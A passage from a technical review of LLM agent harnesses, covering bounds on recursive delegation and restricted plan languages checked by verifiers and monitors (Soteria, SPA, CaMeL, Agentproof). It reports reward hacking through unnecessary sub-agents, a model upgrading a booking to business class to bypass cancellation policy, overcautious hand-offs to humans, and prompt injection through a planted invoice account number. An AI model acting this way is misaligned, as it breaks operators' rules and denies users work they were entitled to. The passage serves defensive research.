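agents. With b = 20 and d = 3, that is 8,421. If nothing limits b, the total has no limit either, and Qwen3-Coder's thousands of calls needed only one level.

**Operators run by the harness** are another protection. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes one called LLM-Map, which is part of the Lossless Context Management system built into the coding agent Volt. The model specifies a file of items, a prompt and a format for the results. The harness then calls a model on every item, checks the format of each result and retries failures up to a fixed number of times. The number of calls therefore has a known limit, and the called models can't call other models.

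Volt scored 74.8 on OOLONG, compared with 70.3 for Claude Code, when both mainly used Claude Opus 4.6. Volt was slightly behind on texts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and ahead on all longer ones. These scores exclude tasks on which the model recognized the test data. Including those tasks narrows the gap, with Volt at 74.3 and Claude Code at 72.0.

LCM has a second operator, Agentic-Map, which starts a full agent for each item. These agents can call Agentic-Map themselves. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no endless recursion, probably because each level of calls worked on something smaller, such as the files within one repository.

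*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) proves this observation for a system in which every split must make the input smaller. For example, if calls keep halving a text of one million tokens until each piece has at most 10,000, there are exactly seven levels of splitting and 128 pieces. In tests with nine models, the system beat ordinary Recursive Language Models in 29 of 36 comparisons and ran 3.3 to 4.1 times faster.

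### Does keeping some of the work guarantee an end?

Unlike a piece of text, many delegated tasks, such as fixing a bug, have no obvious size to measure. For these, LCM has a third protection. To start another agent, a sub-agent must state which work it is delegating and which work it will still do itself. If it names nothing to keep, the harness rejects the call. Ehrlich and Blackman claim that this guarantees termination without a depth limit, because every call must reduce the caller's responsibility.

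LCM's guarantee that delegation will end doesn't hold. It would require something like a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every nested call and can't fall forever. LCM's agents describe in words what they delegate and what they keep, and nothing measures either part. Suppose a sub-agent delegates "fix the bug" and keeps "check the result", and each later agent does the same. Every agent in the chain has named some work of its own, but none fixes the bug.

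A chain of delegating agents is guaranteed to end only if each agent keeps at least some minimum amount of work m, which limits a task of size w to w/m nested calls. Measuring the work would not be enough without this minimum, because if every agent keeps half of its task and delegates the other half, the delegated part shrinks to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without reaching zero. In practice the task may also grow, as when an agent that has to check one file finds ten more that need checking.

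The rule also has an exception for tasks that an agent starts in parallel, because Ehrlich and Blackman regard these as siblings and not as a nested chain. But if the parallel agents can start parallel tasks themselves, an agent could avoid the rule at every level by pairing its whole task with a trivial one.

The rule may still prevent most runaway delegation by making the model reason about what it delegates. Ehrlich and Blackman observed no runaway delegation in their tests, but they used OOLONG, where one pass over the items is usually enough, so agents had little need to delegate repeatedly.

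LCM has a sounder safeguard for summarizing old messages. The harness counts the tokens in each summary. If a summary is no shorter than the original, the harness requests bullet points at half the target length. If those are no shorter either, it cuts the text to 512 tokens without using a model.

A budget could protect delegation in the same way. Suppose the first agent has an allowance of 100 agents, including itself, and every agent must divide the rest of its allowance among the agents it starts. Then at most 100 agents can ever run, whatever they write about the work they keep. If each agent also has a step limit and each step has a time limit, the whole system must stop.

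### Training agents to delegate

Most of these systems use models that were not trained to delegate. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained Qwen3-8B to do so on about 1,000 runs by a larger model, after removing runs that scored zero or ended after a single turn. This improved its scores as a recursive agent by a median of 28 percent and made it more than three times as fast.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, went further and trained agents at every level by trial and error. An agent's reward is

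own success + λ × (share of its sub-agents that succeed)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation and can be zero. Using the *share* matters. When they rewarded the *number* of successful sub-agents instead, the model learned to launch many of them on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success on the real tasks fell sharply.

The experiments compared recursive agents with single agents trained on the same problems. The times below cover only tasks on which both kinds of agent succeeded at least partly.

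| Task | Single agent | Recursive agent | Time, single | Time, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, all levels | 73% | 96% | 35.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Crafting game, hard level | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |
| Questions about long transcripts | 20.3 points | 32.0 points | 12.6 s | 175.4 s |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s | 233.0 s |

In the crafting game, an agent makes an item from ingredients that it may first have to make from other ingredients. The recursive and non-recursive agents had both trained only on medium problems, and both had enough context for the hard ones, so extra context doesn't explain why the recursive agents did better. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the recursive agents' faster learning to separate feedback on each subtask and to practice on the easier problems that delegation creates.

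Recursion saved time only when subtasks could run in parallel. In the crafting game, 84 percent of sub-agents ran at the same time as others. In web research, where each question usually depended on the previous answer, fewer than 2 percent did, and the recursive agent was about 18 times slower.

The trained agents also adjusted their recursion depth to the task. They used up to ten levels in the crafting game, although training had allowed only six, but almost always used just one for the transcripts. This is good evidence that deep recursion can be useful, at least when a task consists of smaller tasks of the same kind.

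### When subtasks need to share what they know

Separate contexts are a problem when one subtask affects another. *RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but puts everything in one context. Its system, ReCAP, has the model write a list of subtasks and start on the first, breaking it down further if necessary. After each subtask, the harness shows the model the rest of the parent task's plan again, and the model can revise it. The model therefore still has the plan even when older messages drop out of the context.

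Using GPT-4o in a cooking simulator, ReCAP completed 70 percent of the recipes, compared with 40 percent for ADaPT, which gives subtasks separate contexts, and 38 percent for ReAct, which chooses one step at a time. On recipes with waiting times, during which the agent can work on something else, ReCAP completed 53 percent, ADaPT 14 percent and ReAct 24 percent. The ReCAP team had to adapt ADaPT to the simulator themselves. In one case, lettuce was lying on the cutting board where an onion had to go. ReAct kept stacking the onion on the lettuce and taking it off again, while ReCAP moved the lettuce to a table.

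On a burger recipe, ReCAP succeeded 80 percent of the time with unlimited recursion depth, 60 percent with four levels, 10 percent with three and never with two. A low depth limit can thus prevent an agent from breaking its task into steps it can carry out. On household tasks in ALFWorld, ReCAP succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for ReAct, but cost about three times as much. On fact-checking tasks of at most ten steps, the two were equally accurate.

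### Newer models

Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent models in these experiments. Better models should make fewer syntax errors, and Ehrlich and Blackman accept that harness-run loops may matter less once models reliably write good loops themselves. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) already leaves this kind of control to the model. Its agents can write scripts that start many full agents, and their instructions let them decide how to divide the work.

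Even when a model delegates without mistakes, each new agent adds overhead because it has to read its instructions and report back. *Spine* (2026) notes that both Codex and Claude Code can now start sub-agents, and that this overhead grows as subtasks get smaller. It proposes recording how a task is divided separately from which agent does each part, so that an agent can define a small subtask and still do the work itself.

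## Can a restricted plan language make an agent's plans checkable before it acts?

A language model allowed to write any Python program can write one that no checker can analyze. A designer can avoid this by giving the model a smaller plan language that can express the task but is simple enough for a program to work out everything a plan might do. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer compares this to Java, which checks a program for certain kinds of error before running it. The model may need several attempts to write an acceptable plan, but the check is automatic and doesn't depend on trusting the model.

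Some of the restricted languages described earlier guarantee that a plan ends. An agent with access to a booking system or a mailbox also needs a guarantee that it won't break the rules while carrying out the plan.

### An airline cancellation in Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has language models write plans for tasks such as canceling a flight reservation, then checks the plans with Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. A Soteria plan is a graph of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold before the agent may take that transition.

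Suppose an airline has two rules. Before canceling, the agent must confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. A model writes this plan:

```
LOOK UP:    get the reservation; go to CHECK AGE
CHECK AGE:  compute the hours since booking; go to DECIDE
DECIDE:     if hours <= 24, go to CANCEL
            otherwise, stop without canceling
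CANCEL:     cancel the reservation; finish
```

Every tool has a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition that its result will satisfy. Soteria goes through the plan and builds a formula Σ(s) for each state s, describing all the values the plan's variables could have there. It then sends Dafny four kinds of condition, where g stands for a guard and P for a tool's precondition:

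| Question | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does every tool call have valid inputs? | Σ(s) and g together imply P | The plan has a valid reservation number when it reaches CANCEL |
| Can the plan get stuck? | Σ(s) implies that at least one guard holds | "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case |
| Can the plan reach every state? | Some values satisfy Σ(s) | Some bookings are less than 24 hours old |
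| Does every path obey the rules? | Each rule holds at the end of every path | Every cancellation follows a check for flown flights |

The plan fails the last test. For the proof, Soteria adds a log of tool calls to the plan. The first rule then requires that every log entry cancelling a reservation come after an entry showing that the agent checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none. The log for this plan contains a cancellation but no such check, so Dafny reports an error. Soteria returns the error to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. To pass, the plan needs both the missing check and a branch that stops if the check finds that the passenger has already flown.

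Soteria also records which tool results each value depends on. One rule requires a refund amount to come from a reservation the agent has looked up, so a plan with an invented amount fails. A plan that uses the right reservation but calculates the amount wrongly can still pass.

Soteria rejects any plan whose transitions form a cycle. This lets Dafny go through the states in order, but the model can't write a plan that searches for flights until one has a free seat. The language does have a step that applies an operation to every item on a list, but the repetition stays inside that single step, as with LCM's operators. Open-ended repetition can happen only between plans, such as when Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation.

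Models can also build plans from reusable sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancellation and refunds. Soteria checks each sub-plan once and then treats it as a tool with its own contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 38 of 60 plans passed every check without sub-plans, and 65 of 68 passed with them. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8, and the remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which are easier to correct than rule violations.

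### What verification and monitoring each contributed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 long tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark involving files, documents and a command line. They compared it with the same models without safeguards and with three systems that monitor tool calls during execution. A task counts as a success in the table only if the agent completed it without breaking any formal rule. Each cell gives the result for the best alternative first, then the result for Soteria.

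| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations, while every alternative had at least five on each set of tasks. But Soteria includes a monitor that blocks any call that would break a rule, and He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules. The result therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules cover everything the airline cares about.

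The success rates are better evidence because the benchmarks' own evaluators checked whether the agent had completed each task, but they come from only one attempt per task. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and a monitoring system called AgentSpec averaged 48.0 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

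He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans too | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor too | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

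Verification alone removed only three violations for each model. One reason is that Soteria falls back on the best partly verified plan when retries run out. The other is that a language model carries out the plan, and by default Soteria lets it make calls that aren't in the plan. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, so most of its 12 remaining violations probably came from departing from the plan.

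The monitor eliminated violations and produced the largest rise in success. When it blocks a call, it returns the rule the call would break, and the model can use the plan to see what it could do next. None of the four configurations has the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on having both.

### Why not just monitor the agent?

Monitoring is easier than verification because a monitor has the actual results of earlier calls and checks only the next one, while a verifier must account for every result that the contracts permit. But a monitor that checks one call at a time can't determine what the agent will do later. For example, one of the Toolathlon rules requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. The monitor can't determine at the time of the write whether the agent will do this, but a verifier can reject a plan if any path omits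 the read.

A monitor may also stop an agent without helping it finish the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each tool call before it ran. On shop tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the judge caught up to 94 percent of the calls that broke the rules, yet the agent completed fewer than 1 percent of the tasks safely. The agent completed none safely without the judge, so the judge didn't cause these failures. The extra planning and judging more than doubled the number of tokens used. The experiment used only small models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may recover better after a blocked call.

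The most common violation in the shop tasks was an invented identifier, such as a customer name and postcode. Sah and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to check whether each identifier came from an earlier tool result. Soteria records where values come from, which allows this kind of check both in the plan and during execution.

### SPA and the flow of data

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use a restricted language to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text in an email or web page in the hope that an agent will treat it as an instruction. In SPA, a language model writes the complete plan before any tool runs and never sees the results, so nothing in an email can add a step to the current plan. A plan can contain only six kinds of step:

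| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | Loads a result saved from an earlier request |
| Tool | Calls a tool |
| Quarantined model | Has a model without tools turn text into data in a fixed format |
| Display | Shows something to the user |
| Condition | Makes one simple test and chooses a branch |
| Loop | Runs the same steps once for each item in a collection |

A fixed plan can still do harm if an attacker controls the data it uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The agent can take all the right steps and still send the money to an account number that an attacker put in the invoice.

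SPA therefore gives each value a level of confidentiality c and a level of trust i. If the levels are simple numbers, a value that depends on two others gets the labels

c = max(c₁, c₂) and i = min(i₁, i₂)

When a step combines two sources, the result is as confidential as the more confidential source and as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. A tool call passes the check if the confidentiality of its data, c, is no higher than the tool may receive and the trustworthiness, i, is no lower than the tool requires. Steps inside a branch also take on the labels of the test that led to them. Otherwise, untrusted text could determine *whether* the agent makes a payment, even if it had no effect on the amount or the account.

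The restricted language makes these labels easy to compute. Conditions can't contain calculations, and a variable created inside a loop disappears at the end of each pass. One pass can't change the labels for the next, so the checker only has to go through the loop once, however many items the collection turns out to have.

In the invoice example, the email has a low trust level, and so does the account number that the quarantined model extracts from it. If the payment tool requires a high trust level, SPA rejects the plan before anyone has opened the email, so it rejects the plan even if the invoice is genuine.

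Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel and banking tasks with simulated attacks.

| Configuration | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no data-flow checks | 53.0% | 4 of 949 |
| Fixed plan with data-flow checks | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |

The checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. They rejected about 53 percent of all plans, usually because the plan passed the untrusted output of one tool to another that required trusted input. A rejection ends the request, because SPA doesn't let the model revise its plan. Revising often wouldn't help. For example, any plan to pay an emailed invoice has to use the account number in the email, which is untrusted.

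In the experiment, the checks stopped only four attacks, because hardly any succeeded even without them. The experiment didn't include an ordinary agent for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the fixed plan stopped the other attacks or they would have failed anyway. The argument for the checks is that they also cover attacks nobody has tried yet, as long as the labels are correct.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text, but its plans are programs in restricted Python. As Girrens and Wang describe it, CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy on which values it accepts. These policies can be more precise than SPA's labels, but someone has to write each one correctly, whereas SPA applies the same rule to every tool.

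CaMeL applies its policies when the program calls a tool, so it only has to check the branch the program takes. SPA rejects a plan if any branch might break the rule. The drawback is that CaMeL may stop a program halfway through. Girrens and Wang didn't test the two systems against each other.

### Checking workflows that people write

Programmers can run similar checks on agents whose control flow they write themselves. In frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, an agent's workflow is a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls or requests for human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts this graph from workflows written in any of four frameworks and searches it for defects.

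In one example, a programmer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, so those replies are never sent. A test that used only urgent emails, which still get replies, would miss the error. Agentproof finds it by looking for nodes with no way out, and prints the path to the node where the plan gets stuck.

It can also check rules about order, such as "after drafting an email, get a human review before drafting another". It turns the rule into a small state machine that tracks whether a review is due, then searches all combinations of workflow node and machine state. With 12 nodes and two states, there are only 24 combinations. The search treats every branch as possible, so it may warn about a path the agent would never take.

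Agentproof found structural defects in 5 of 18 workflows, and 10 had no step for human approval. These numbers don't show how common such defects are in practice, because Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), repeats the percentages without mentioning this.

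Unlike Soteria, Agentproof accepts workflows with cycles. It checks that the agent can reach an exit from every node. This check caught a brainstorming workflow whose agents would have taken turns forever. But if a language model decides at each turn whether to leave the cycle, the check can't show that the model ever will.

### What a passed check assumes

A plan that passes is safe only if the specification captures what its author meant. In Meijer's example, the request is to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. If the specification requires only that both files be gone afterward, a plan that deletes every text file passes. The specification also has to require that all other files remain, which is another instance of the frame problem.

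Language models can help write specifications, but people still have to check them. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated planning problems from English into PDDL. Its translations were valid PDDL 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of their three benchmarks, checking a model's draft rules against the written policy. They still had to correct some rules and add missing ones when they audited their results.

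The tools must also behave as their contracts describe. Soteria compares each result with the contract and stops if they don't match, but by then the call has already taken effect. Agentproof depends on reading the workflow correctly. In LangGraph workflows, it identifies human approval by looking for "human" in a node's name, so it can miss an approval step named "manager review".

Finally, the agent must follow the plan. In SPA, an ordinary program executes the plan exactly as written, much as PLEXIL's executive does. Soteria has a strict mode that allows only the calls the plan permits at each step, but its main experiments used the looser mode with the monitor.

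### Does restriction exclude too much useful work?

SPA's fall from 53 to 29 percent shows how much a restriction can lower performance. The drop was similar with Soteria on Toolathlon, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of the tasks without a safeguard and 18.6 percent with Soteria. Both Toolathlon figures include completed tasks in which the agent broke a rule.

Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, SPA's planner never receives the list, so it can't determine which tools the plan will need. Dantas and colleagues make the same objection to static checks in general, because most of these checks require a finite plan fixed beforehand and most agents decide what to do as they go.

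A system can get around this by planning in stages, as Soteria does in conversations. The model reads the to-do list first, then writes a new plan for the system to check. But text in the email can now influence that plan, so the protection depends entirely on the checks.

Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by letting a plan raise a value's trust level after an explicit check. For the invoice, the user could confirm the account number before the agent pays. This works if requests for confirmation are rare. Meijer warns that people who must constantly approve tool calls start clicking "Allow" without reading.

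A looser mode of execution can also help when a plan leaves out a harmless step. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation. Soteria's strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan, while the looser mode allows it because it breaks no rule.

Some of the lost tasks are not real losses. In one airline run without a safeguard, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then canceled it. The benchmark gave the run full credit, although the airline's policy doesn't allow this workaround. On Toolathlon, some of the rules matter less. An agent breaks a rule if it doesn't read a file back, but the file may still be correct.

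A plan in a restricted language can also help an agent complete more tasks. Without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 often looked up everything it needed for a shop task and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required kind of change in 57 percent of the tasks that called for one. With Soteria, whose plans specified which change to make and when, it did so every time. The extra planning raised the average cost of a shop task from 37 to 64 cents.
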